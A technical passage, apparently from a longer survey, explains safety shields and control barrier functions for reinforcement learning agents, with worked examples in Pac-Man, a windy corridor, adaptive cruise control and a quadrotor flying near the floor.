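where the sum runs over the disturbances w, and V stays at 1 in the failure set. Leaving out the minimum gives the risk of each action separately, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With no limit on the number of steps, the risks in the corridor are:

| Cell | Risk after −1 | Risk after 0 | Risk after +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
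| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 11.0% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 19.9% | 100% |

### From watching ghosts to blocking moves

Jansen and colleagues let each ghost roam in small mazes and count its moves. They group the counts by the ghost's position and by Pac-Man's zone relative to the ghost, such as "near and to the north". If a ghost at some junction went north in 70 of 100 cases with Pac-Man in that zone, that move has a probability of 0.7 in the model. With zones, the researchers need far less data than if they counted separately for every position of Pac-Man. They can also use the results in larger mazes, assuming the ghost reacts only to the zone. Even so, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it takes about 740 independent observations to be 95% confident that one estimated probability is within 0.05 of the truth.

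The shield's model contains the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is. It leaves out the dots, which affect the score but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. This cuts the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². That is still too many to analyse at once, so the program looks only ten steps ahead, treats each decision separately and ignores ghosts too far away to matter within that time.

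The shield then compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. It permits an action u if

δ × risk(u) ≤ least risk

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the least risk, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move. If the agent stops making progress, the designer can lower δ for a while without repeating the risk calculations.

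Oddly, at the edge of the safe set the rule can forbid a small risk and permit a much larger one. In cell 3 of the corridor, standing still has zero risk, so no positive δ permits stepping to cell 4, even though that step has a risk of only 1.1%. In cell 5, where every move is dangerous, δ = 0.5 permits standing still at a risk of 19.9%.

### Scores in the maze and the warehouse

Pac-Man earns 10 points for a dot and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses a point per step and 500 if a ghost catches him. Jansen and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent for 300 games on each of four mazes:

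| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1 hour | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

In the largest maze, the shielded agent still lost but survived long enough to collect at least 84 dots in an average game. The agent knew only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away, so the table shows how much a shield helps a weak player during training. In a second experiment, the agent drove a forklift in a warehouse with other forklifts. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, 59% when it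 covered four and 71% when it covered eight. Covering more than eight made little further difference.

Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to stop the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. A shortcut in the calculation may also have contributed. The program calculates the risk from each ghost separately, then combines the results as though they were independent. If Pac-Man is in a passage with a ghost at each end, he can escape either ghost by running towards the other, so both separate risks may be low even though he is trapped.

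### Small risks that add up

Suppose an agent in cell 5 of the corridor uses the δ = 0.5 shield and always stands still. The shield permits this every time, on the assumption that the agent will step back afterwards. The agent has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of failing within ten steps, and it is certain to fail eventually if it keeps standing still. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make failure likely. They mention a stricter shield that permits only actions whose risk stays below a fixed limit even if the worst choices follow, but this may leave the agent with no permitted action.

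Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk within a chosen limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects that limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of the usual kind can do both. In their counterexample, the agent is sent at random to one of two places with equal probability. In each place it can choose a safe action or a fatal one, and the limit on failure is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the first place respects the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that never interferes with either policy has to permit the fatal action in both places, so it also permits a policy that always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the place the agent reached, not on what the agent would have done in the other.

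The shield therefore needs an assumption about behaviour on the branches it cannot observe. Heck and colleagues found that a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst behaviour there, permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best behaviour and restricts the agent only after it has taken too much risk on its actual path. It blocked few actions, but its safety guarantee is limited. Their preferred solution resolves the conflict in advance, for example by permitting the fatal action only at the first location. It starts from a safe shield and adds permitted actions for particular histories as long as the total risk stays within the limit. This kept the full guarantee and permitted significantly more actions than the pessimistic shield, although the list of histories can become very long.

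Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask the agent for more information instead. The agent starts with a budget y, the probability of failure it may still use up. Along with each action it states how much budget v(x′) it wants to have in each possible next state x′. The shield accepts if every v(x′) is at least the lowest failure probability achievable from x′, and if

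Σ P(x′ | x, u) v(x′) ≤ y

In the counterexample, the agent can claim a budget of 1 for the first place and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. It commits to this split before the random outcome is known, so it cannot use the same budget twice.

In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 3 with a budget of 5% may walk to cell 4 and step back. It must reserve at least 11.0% for cell 5 in case of a gust, which uses 0.1 × 11.0%, or 1.1 percentage points, of its budget. If no gust comes, it returns to cell 3 with at most (5 − 1.1)/0.9, or 4.3%. Over four more trips without a gust, the budget falls to 3.6%, 2.8%, 1.9% and then 0.8%, which is below the 1.1% needed for cell 4, so the shield blocks a sixth trip. If the agent reserves no more than it must, its total probability of failure is about 4.5%. Without a budget, an agent that made 100 such trips would fail with probability 67%.

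### Probabilities that are wrong

A worst-case shield depends on which disturbances are possible, but a probabilistic one also depends on how often they occur. If the true probability of a gust is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk from cell 4 is 4.8%, more than four times the calculated figure, because a failure takes two gusts in close succession. Ghost models can also be wrong in other ways, since a ghost may behave differently in positions that the zones group together.

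An earlier shield by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, needed the exact probabilities. The 2026 version accepts a set of possible values for each probability, which a program can estimate from recorded data with a stated confidence. Each risk calculation then uses the worst values in the set. Suppose the gust's probability is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0.15, the risk is 2.6% from cell 4 and 17.2% from cell 5. With a limit of 2%, a designer who used this range would not let the agent start in cell 4, although the single estimate of 0.1 would have allowed it.

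Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield is sound and optimal for such a model, meaning that it admits exactly the policies that respect the limit. More data narrows the sets, so the shield becomes less restrictive. In their experiments, agents with shields built from single estimates could break the safety limit, while agents with the new shields respected it and earned more reward as the number of samples grew. The confidence applies only to the environment that produced the data, so if someone reprograms the ghosts afterwards, the designer needs new data.

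### Looking a few steps ahead

There are good reasons to use a short horizon. In an endless game, a ghost will often catch Pac-Man eventually, so every action may have a risk of 100% over unlimited time. Errors in the learned probabilities also accumulate as the program looks further ahead. But danger may lie just beyond a short horizon. In cell 3 of the corridor, the move +1 has zero risk over two steps, because the agent can walk to cell 4 and step back without reaching cell 6. Over three steps, the risk is 1%.

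For the largest Pac-Man maze, the program had to run 269,426 analyses in advance, many of them for situations the agent would never meet. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead run the analyses between decisions. For example, a robot that enters a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the far end. While it travels, the program calculates the risk of each possible next move, taking into account everywhere the other robots could be by then. The researchers tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake and found that the program could compute shields efficiently during play.

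The calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, so the robot must be able to wait if the result is late. It also still has a finite horizon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points, but a trap can be longer than that.

A program can run an Atari 2600 game itself ahead of time, so nobody needs to estimate probabilities or write a model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as avoiding the cars in *Freeway*, and checked six trained agents by exploring their play from every random start. For 24 of the properties, no agent complied. Some agents met demanding requirements such as never dying, yet many broke simple ones such as staying within bounds.

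The shield tries out every continuation in the emulator for a limited number of steps and discards actions that can lead to a violation. It then takes the remaining action that the agent rates highest. With the shield, all six agents satisfied the properties that need little foresight and some of the difficult ones. Looking much further soon takes too much computation, because an Atari joystick has up to 18 distinct inputs and five moves already give about 1.9 million sequences. Outside a game, the designer usually has no exact copy of the environment to run ahead and must go back to estimating a model.

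### When the agent cannot see the whole state

All the shields described so far require knowing where everything is. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) drop this requirement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their program keeps a list of all the states the system might be in. After each action, it works out which states could follow and removes those that contradict the new observation. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still guarantee safety from every list that could result.

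Suppose the agent in the corridor knows only that it is in cell 2 or cell 3. The shield blocks +1 because that move would be a mistake in cell 3. After a step back, the agent must be in cell 1 or cell 2, so the shield permits +1 again. A list of possible states can be unsafe even if every state on it is safe, because one state may require a move left and another a move right.

This shield uses worst-case reasoning again and needs no probabilities. If the only aim is to avoid failure, the model only has to be conservative, like the water tank's. If the agent must also reach a target, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, because the only route to the target might otherwise depend on a transition that doesn't exist. The shield keeps the agent out of dead ends, so an agent that keeps trying all permitted actions reaches the target with probability 1, but there is no limit on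 how long this takes.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six grid tasks, including refuelling a vehicle and evading a moving robot. They trained agents with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, and counted the violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. The averages over the six tasks were:

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
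|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield helped it learn but did not prevent violations. The shield's benefit varied between tasks. In a task with obstacles, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. In the evasion task, collisions were so rare that the shield made little difference to the reward, and an agent moving at random with the shield reached the goal in only 8% of episodes.

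The 2022 work on Snake had worse results from removing a shield. In most of its experiments, agents trained behind a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one, even if the training penalised them for blocked actions. One likely reason is that the agents in the grid tasks kept learning after the shield began to disappear, and so experienced the consequences of their mistakes. Fading out a shield therefore suits a simulator, where 27 violations do no harm. Because five violations remained after training, an agent would still need its shield in a setting where failure is unacceptable.

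## A car following a driver it cannot control

A program can list the states of the corridor, the water tank and the mazes. But a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead can take any value within a range, and a fine grid over several such quantities has too many cells to list. A control barrier function replaces the list with a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is allowed to be. The filter limits how fast h can fall.

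*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed on an open road and slows the car behind slower traffic. The controller chooses the force on the car's wheels. The disturbance is the driver ahead, who may brake or accelerate within known limits.

### A formula for the distance

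The state consists of the car's own speed v, the lead car's speed v_L and the gap D between them. Air resistance only helps with braking, so it is safe to ignore it and treat the car's acceleration a as the controllable input. The lead car's acceleration a_L is uncontrollable. The state then changes at these rates:

dv/dt = a

dv_L/dt = a_L

dD/dt = v_L − v

A rule of thumb for drivers puts the smallest safe distance in metres at half the speedometer reading in km/h. With speed in metres per second, that is 1.8 times the speed, which gives

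h = D − 1.8 v

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the rule requires a gap of 45 m, so a car with a gap of 50 m has h = 5 m.

To keep h from becoming negative, the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive rate constant, here 0.5 per second. When h is 0, it may not fall any further. When h is large, it may fall quickly. The condition implies that h(t) is at least h(0) multiplied by e^(−γt), so a value that starts positive can shrink towards zero but never cross it. Ames and colleagues point out that earlier methods did not let h fall at all, which would stop a car 150 m behind another from closing up.

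In the cruise control example, dh/dt = v_L − v − 1.8a. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ ( v_L − v + 0.5 (D − 1.8v) ) / 1.8

The acceleration appears here only because h contains the car's own speed. If the designer had chosen h = D − 2, to keep the cars 2 m apart, dh/dt would be v_L − v, and the condition would not limit the command.

Suppose the car is doing 25 m/s with a gap of 50 m, and the lead car is doing 20 m/s. The limit is (20 − 25 + 2.5)/1.8, or −1.39 m/s², so the car has to brake gently. If the lead car is doing only 10 m/s, the limit is (10 − 25 + 2.5)/1.8, or −6.94 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

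Both calculations assume that the filter knows the lead car's speed exactly. In general, some input w is uncertain, and the filter has to find a command that works for every value of w in the model:

max over u of min over w of ∇h(x) · f(x, u, w) ≥ −γh(x)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇h(x) · f is the resulting rate of change of h. The filter chooses u first, as in the cautious version of the ledge example. If a poor radar shows only that the lead car's speed is between 10 and 20 m/s, the filter has to assume 10 m/s and brake at 6.94 m/s².

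### Changing the command as little as possible

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the agent's proposal:

minimise (u − u_agent)²

subject to the barrier condition and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The constraints are linear because dh/dt depends linearly on the acceleration. Computers solve such problems fast enough to control a moving machine, and Ames and colleagues cite related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

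With a single command, the filter only has to cap the proposed acceleration. When the limit is −1.39 m/s², it replaces a proposal of +1 with −1.39 and passes a proposal of −2 unchanged. This filter can make a small correction, whereas a shield for the water tank chooses between "open" and "closed".

In the 2016 work, a quadratic program chose the wheel force directly, without a learning agent. It treated the safe distance as a hard constraint and the desired speed as a soft one, which it could relax for a penalty. A simulated car with a desired speed of 22 m/s started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car moving at 10 m/s. It kept a safe distance throughout, but because nothing limited the wheel force, it accelerated and braked harder than the comfort limit of 0.25 g.

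### When the brakes are too weak

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most 4 m/s². When the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s, the filter requires an acceleration of −6.94 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, so the quadratic program is infeasible.

A larger γ would hide the problem only briefly. With γ = 1.6, the limit at a gap of 50 m is −3.89 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. But when the gap reaches 45 m, h is 0, so the car would need (10 − 25)/1.8, or −8.33 m/s², whatever the value of γ. The brakes can't deliver that, so the set of states where h is at least 0 is not a safe set for this car. If the car brakes fully from the 50 m gap and the lead car holds 10 m/s, h becomes negative after about 0.8 seconds. The cars do not collide, since the gap shrinks by only 15²/(2 × 4), or 28.1 m, but the car breaks the rule the filter was supposed to enforce.

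The result is worse if the lead car can brake at 8 m/s². A car braking at a constant rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops:

- The following car needs 25²/(2 × 4) = 78.1 m.
- The lead car, starting at 10 m/s, needs 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m.

The gap must cover the difference, which is 71.9 m. This assumes that the following car brakes fully at the same moment as the lead car, without any reaction delay, and that it may stop right behind the lead car's bumper. Keeping a distance of 1.8 times the current speed throughout the stop takes more room, and Ames and colleagues derive a formula for it. At 25 m/s, the requirements compare as follows:

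| Lead car's speed | Limit on acceleration at a 50 m gap | Gap needed to avoid a collision | Gap needed to keep the 1.8-second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | −1.39 m/s² | 53.1 m | 59.6 m |
| 10 m/s | −6.94 m/s² | 71.9 m | 78.4 m |

The first row is more worrying. The filter finds a solution and brakes gently, but the car is already 3.1 m too close to avoid a collision if the lead car makes an emergency stop. This happens because a_L does not appear in dh/dt. The lead driver's braking changes the speed v_L first and h only afterwards, so taking the worst case over a_L at each moment does not change the limit.

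The remedy is to build the stopping distances into the function:

h_stop = D − v²/(2 × 4) + v_L²/(2 × 8)

Now a_L does appear in the rate of change. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the terms in v_L cancel and leave

dh_stop/dt = −v (1 + a/4)

Full braking, a = −4, makes this zero, so while the following car is at least as fast as the lead car, it can always keep h_stop from falling, even if the lead car brakes as hard as it can. The filter also starts to act much earlier. When the following car is travelling at 25 m/s and the lead car at 20 m/s, with a gap of 100 m and γ = 0.5, the filter already requires braking at 0.25 m/s².

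Ames and colleagues built two barriers of this kind, which also preserve the 1.8-second distance. One describes the largest safe set that the braking limits allow if rolling resistance is ignored. The other uses a simpler formula and keeps a larger distance. In simulation, cars with either barrier began braking earlier than before and respected the distance and force limits. For lane keeping, they applied the same idea to sideways motion, subtracting the distance the car would drift before steering could stop the drift. They left open how to find such barriers for systems in general.

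### Learning to drive in the middle of a queue

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) applied a filter of this kind to a learning agent. They simulated five cars on a straight road, with the agent controlling the acceleration of the fourth. The reward favoured saving fuel and staying at least 3 m from the neighbouring cars, while the filter enforced a minimum of 2 m.

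The other four cars followed fixed driving rules with random variations. The fifth car adjusted its speed to the third and ignored the agent's car between them, so the agent often had to accelerate to avoid being hit from behind. The car ahead therefore sets an upper limit on the agent's acceleration, and the car behind sets a lower limit. If the car ahead requires braking at 2 m/s² and the car behind requires accelerating at 1 m/s², no command satisfies both.

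The agent received every car's position, speed and acceleration, but the filter's model left out the friction on the agent's own car and had the wrong values for how strongly the other drivers react. Cheng and colleagues estimated the model's errors with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and how uncertain that prediction is. After each episode, they compared the measured next states with those the model had predicted and fitted the process to the differences.

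The filter works in discrete time steps, and h may shrink by at most a fraction η per step. In simplified notation, the program finds the smallest correction c to the agent's command:

minimise |c| + Kε

subject to predicted next h − kσ ≥ (1 − η)h − ε and the limits on acceleration

The prediction includes the Gaussian process's estimate, and σ is the uncertainty about h. With k = 2, the filter uses the lower end of a 95% interval. As the agent gathers data, σ shrinks and the filter restricts the agent less. The slack ε keeps the program solvable when no command meets the condition, and its penalty K is so large, for example 10¹², that the program uses slack only then. If ε never exceeds some maximum, h can fall below zero by at most that maximum divided by η.

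Cheng and colleagues also changed how the agent learns. A separate neural network imitates the filter's past corrections, and its output is added to the agent's proposal before the filter checks the sum. The agent therefore improves on the car's actual behaviour rather than on the unsafe proposals. In a second task, balancing a pendulum, the filter intervened heavily at first and was inactive by the end of training.

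The researchers combined the filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG:

| Algorithm | Safety during training | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO alone | collisions in almost all trials | sometimes found a comparable policy, but less reliably |
| TRPO with filter | no violations | faster, with higher reward |
| DDPG alone | collisions in almost all trials | did not converge on a good policy |
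| DDPG with filter | no violations | better than DDPG alone, but did not converge on a good policy |

The last row shows that safety did not depend on the agent learning to drive well. The difference in learning speed is harder to attribute to the barrier, because only the filtered agents had a model of the cars, the Gaussian process, and the network that imitated corrections.

The simulation allowed accelerations of up to 100 m/s² in either direction, about ten times gravity, so it did not test the method with weak brakes. Cheng and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe set with the same confidence as the interval, provided that the program never needs slack. This requires the interval to be correct throughout the run, but k = 2 gives 95% confidence only for a single prediction. As with the small risks in the corridor, the chance of at least one miss grows over many steps, though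 a miss need not cause a violation. The researchers also assumed that they already had a valid h, and they named learning the safe set as future work.

### Barriers learned from data

For many machines, nobody can write down a formula for the stopping distance. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake, so its stopping distance depends on its attitude and rotation as well as its speed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute the safe set on a grid, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to serve as h.

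Two such methods, *CN-CBF* and *ORN-CBF*, have run on real machines. *CN-CBF* (2026) describes a delivery robot that avoided pedestrians and a small quadrotor that flew among five moving obstacles. The delivery robot's planner had no collision avoidance, so the filter had to provide all of it. In experiments with *ORN-CBF* (2025), a ground robot used a barrier trained only on synthetic data. Measurement noise and model errors occasionally pushed h slightly below zero, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions.

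A network trained on examples may violate the barrier condition between those examples, and a check in one environment does not automatically apply to another. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train one barrier on the vehicle's state relative to a single obstacle and apply it to each obstacle on a new map. They prove that this is valid if the relative state contains enough information to predict its own rate of change. For an aircraft, for example, the barrier needs the direction to the obstacle as well as the distance, because an aircraft approaching from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it down, while one approaching from above can use its engines.

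When information is missing, the condition must hold for the worst value it could take. Bhave and Khound let the control depend on that value, because the missing information is part of the current state rather than a future disturbance. They checked their networks on samples, which gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof. Their safety proof also assumes that one command can satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once. They report that their quadrotor barrier worked on new maps without retraining. The controller they deployed simulated a fallback manoeuvre as an extra safeguard, which the proof does not cover.

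In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi (2026) learns the vehicle's dynamics, the ordinary controller and the barrier from data. The filter's optimization program must respect the actuator limits but may relax the learned barrier, so it always has a solution. In simulated racing on 200 new layouts, the filter eliminated all 12 unsafe episodes without reducing the success rate. However, zero failures in 200 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The filter also cannot guarantee safety when the barrier conflicts with the actuator limits, because the program may then relax the barrier.

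Other researchers keep a barrier already known to be valid and learn the rest. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, train the controller together with parameters such as γ, which designers usually set by hand. The network's structure enforces the constraints, so the controller does not have to solve a quadratic program while it runs. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a filter that is itself learned without a model, but its safety certificate covers only linear systems.

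Weak brakes are still a problem. According to Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, no general method yields a valid barrier when the controls are limited, so engineers often use functions that are only candidates. For cars driven by learned policies, the paper proposes a barrier that simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route. The barrier's value is the smallest clearance during that simulation. Each permitted command leaves this fallback available, so a permitted command also exists at the next step. The stopping-distance formula h_stop works for the same reason, but the simulation can also handle curved lanes and the exact outlines of the cars.

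Xu and colleagues tested their filter on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, covering 115 km. The filtered policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than that of the human drivers. But the proof assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate and share their states and routes without delay. A driver who brakes without warning does not meet that assumption, so a filter that allows for such a driver must keep the longer gap.

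## A quadrotor in wind of unknown strength

An engineer has to find a formula for a control barrier function before using it, and a candidate can fail, as the 1.8-second rule did by requiring more braking than the car had. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead calculates a suitable function from the equations of motion, the limits on the controls and a bound on the disturbance. It treats safety as a game in which the controller steers away from failure while the disturbance pushes towards it.

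*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that learned to fly close to the ground. The agent controls the thrust. The uncontrollable input, whose size is unknown in advance, is any vertical acceleration that the model does not explain, such as that caused by wind or differences between motors.

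### The closest approach to failure

Let ℓ(x) measure how far the state x is from the failure set, with negative values inside it. For a quadrotor in a room, ℓ is the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is closer. The score of a flight is the lowest value of ℓ along the way. The safety value function V(x) is the score of a flight starting from x when the controller maximizes the score and the disturbance minimizes it. If V(x) is 0.3 m, the controller can stay at least 0.3 m from the floor and the ceiling whatever the disturbance does. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more.

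For a game that ends at time T, the value also depends on the current time t. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0

with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

Neither of the two quantities in braces may be negative, and at least one must be zero. Their parts have the following meanings:

- ℓ(x) − V(x, t) is how much closer to failure the system will come than it is now. It is zero if the system is already at its closest approach.
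- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes as time runs out while the state stays the same.
- ∇V · f(x, u, w) is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. The controller picks u to make this rate as high as possible, and the disturbance picks w to make it as low as possible.

If the closest approach still lies ahead, the last two parts sum to zero, so V stays constant while both sides play their best. A program works backwards from time T, where V equals ℓ, much as the removal procedure did in the corridor. If the safe set is not empty, V converges inside it as the time limit grows, and the program can then drop t.

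Unlike in the ledge example, it doesn't matter which moves first for the quadrotor, the thrust or the disturbance. The two contribute separately to the rate of change of V, so the best choice of one does not depend on the other.

The fallback policy is the control that achieves the maximum, which raises V(x) as fast as possible against the worst disturbance. The filter passes the agent's action while V(x) is positive and switches to the fallback policy when V(x) reaches zero.

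A reach-avoid task needs a further function m(x), which is zero or more in the target set and negative outside it. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give the equation for this case. With the signs used here, it is

min{ ℓ(x) − V, max{ m(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } } = 0

with V(x, T) the smaller of ℓ(x) and m(x). The new term m(x) − V gives the system credit for being in the target at any time before T. The term ℓ(x) − V now applies to everything else in the equation, so a path through the failure set earns no credit for reaching the target afterwards.

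### Braking before a wall

Suppose a vehicle is p metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed v. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², and a disturbance can push it towards the wall at up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case it slows down at only 1.5 m/s², so it needs v²/(2 × 1.5) metres to stop. This gives

V(p, v) = p − v²/3

At 3 m/s, the quadrotor needs 3.0 m to stop in the worst-case wind, compared with 2.25 m in still air. If it is 4 m from the wall, V is 1, so it can always stop at least a metre short.

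The formula satisfies the inequality. The distance p shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate w − u, where u is the braking, so V changes at the rate −v + (2v/3)(u − w). The controller maximizes this rate with u = 2, and the disturbance minimizes it with w = 0.5. The rate is then −v + v = 0. The gradient also gives the fallback, which is to brake fully because V falls as the speed rises.

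The distance needed depends heavily on the assumed limit on the disturbance:

| Assumed limit on the disturbance | Distance needed at 3 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 3.0 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 4.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 9.0 m |
| 1.9 m/s² | 45 m |
| 2.0 m/s² or more | the vehicle may never stop |

The safety guarantee fails if the assumed limit on the disturbance is too small. A filter that assumes still air starts braking 2.25 m from the wall, and if the disturbance then pushes the vehicle toward the wall at 0.5 m/s², the vehicle hits it at 1.5 m/s. A limit that is too large severely restricts the agent. With a limit of 1.9 m/s², a vehicle 10 m from the wall may approach it at no more than 1.4 m/s. Above 2 m/s², the safe set is empty because the disturbance can eventually drive the vehicle into the wall from any distance.

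### Learning the bound in flight

Fisac and colleagues avoid having to choose the limit once and for all by estimating it from flight data. Their model of vertical flight has two state variables, the altitude z and the vertical speed v:

dz/dt = v

dv/dt = k u + k₀ − 9.8 + w(z, v)

The thrust command u runs from 0 to 1. The researchers found the constants k and k₀ by running the motors with the quadrotor on a scale. The quadrotor must stay between the floor at 0 m and the ceiling at 2.8 m. An on-board controller handled sideways motion, and a motion-capture system measured the state.

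The method treats w as an unknown function that changes gradually with the state. During the flight, a program subtracts the acceleration predicted by the model from the measured acceleration, which gives a reading of w at the current altitude and speed. A Gaussian process, the tool Cheng and colleagues used for their cars, estimates a mean and standard deviation of w from these readings for every state, including states the quadrotor has not visited. The bounds at each state are the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and w lies between them with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.255 m/s², the bounds are plus or minus 0.5 m/s², the limit in the wall example.

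The program then solves the game again with the new bound. This takes about two seconds, too long to repeat after every reading. Between solutions, the filter therefore checks whether the bound it is using still looks right. It calculates the probability λ(x) that w lies within the old bound, given all the readings so far:

λ(x) = Φ( (b − m)/s ) − Φ( (a − m)/s )

Here a and b are the ends of the old bound, m and s are the latest mean and standard deviation, and Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. Suppose the old bound runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and new readings move the mean from 0 to 0.4, while the standard deviation stays at 0.255. λ falls from 95% to about 65%, although the mean is still inside the bound. The filter switches to the fallback if λ(x) drops below a threshold λ₀, even if V(x) is well above zero.

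Fisac and colleagues prove that a fallback can still help when the bound used to compute it isn't right everywhere. If the bound is right at all the states where V equals some number α ≥ 0, the fallback can keep V from ever falling below α, however wrong the bound is closer to failure. Ideally, the filter would calculate the probability that such an α exists below the current value of V, which would support a guarantee for the rest of the flight. The numerical methods available could handle only about 25 sample points at a time, so in the experiments the filter checked only the quadrotor's current state. This check guarantees, with probability at least λ(x), that the fallback keeps V from falling at that moment.

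The designer can adjust two settings, the 95% and the threshold λ₀. Raising the 95% towards 100% widens the bound and shrinks the safe set, possibly to nothing. Lowering it gives the agent more room but makes later readings more likely to contradict the bound. A λ₀ close to the original 95% triggers the fallback after minor deviations, while a low λ₀ lets the quadrotor fly further into a region where the model is wrong.

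### Falling, doubting and meeting a fan

The agent learned by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that improves its results. Its task was to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. In the flight that tested the filter without a learned bound, the filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor started in mid-air with all the policy's parameters at zero, so the agent first let it fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to hover just above the floor. The agent made little progress for the first 40 seconds, partly because it learned nothing useful about its own commands while the filter was overriding them. The quadrotor never crashed, and after about 60 seconds it roughly followed the target heights, with the filter overriding the agent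 only during steep descents.

Another flight tested the learned bound. It began with the same limit of 1.5 m/s², and after 10 seconds the program computed a new bound from those data. This bound was too narrow, so the resulting safe set was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bound, λ fell below the threshold, and the fallback repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the ground. A bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and λ did not fall below the threshold again. The vehicle had stayed inside this final safe set since the start of the flight.

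For the wind test, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more strongly, and assumed a disturbance of up to 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor, blowing sideways and slightly upwards. The on-board controller needed more effort to hold the vehicle in place, which disturbed its vertical motion, most strongly near the floor. Without the check on λ, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch, switched to the fallback and kept the vehicle out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

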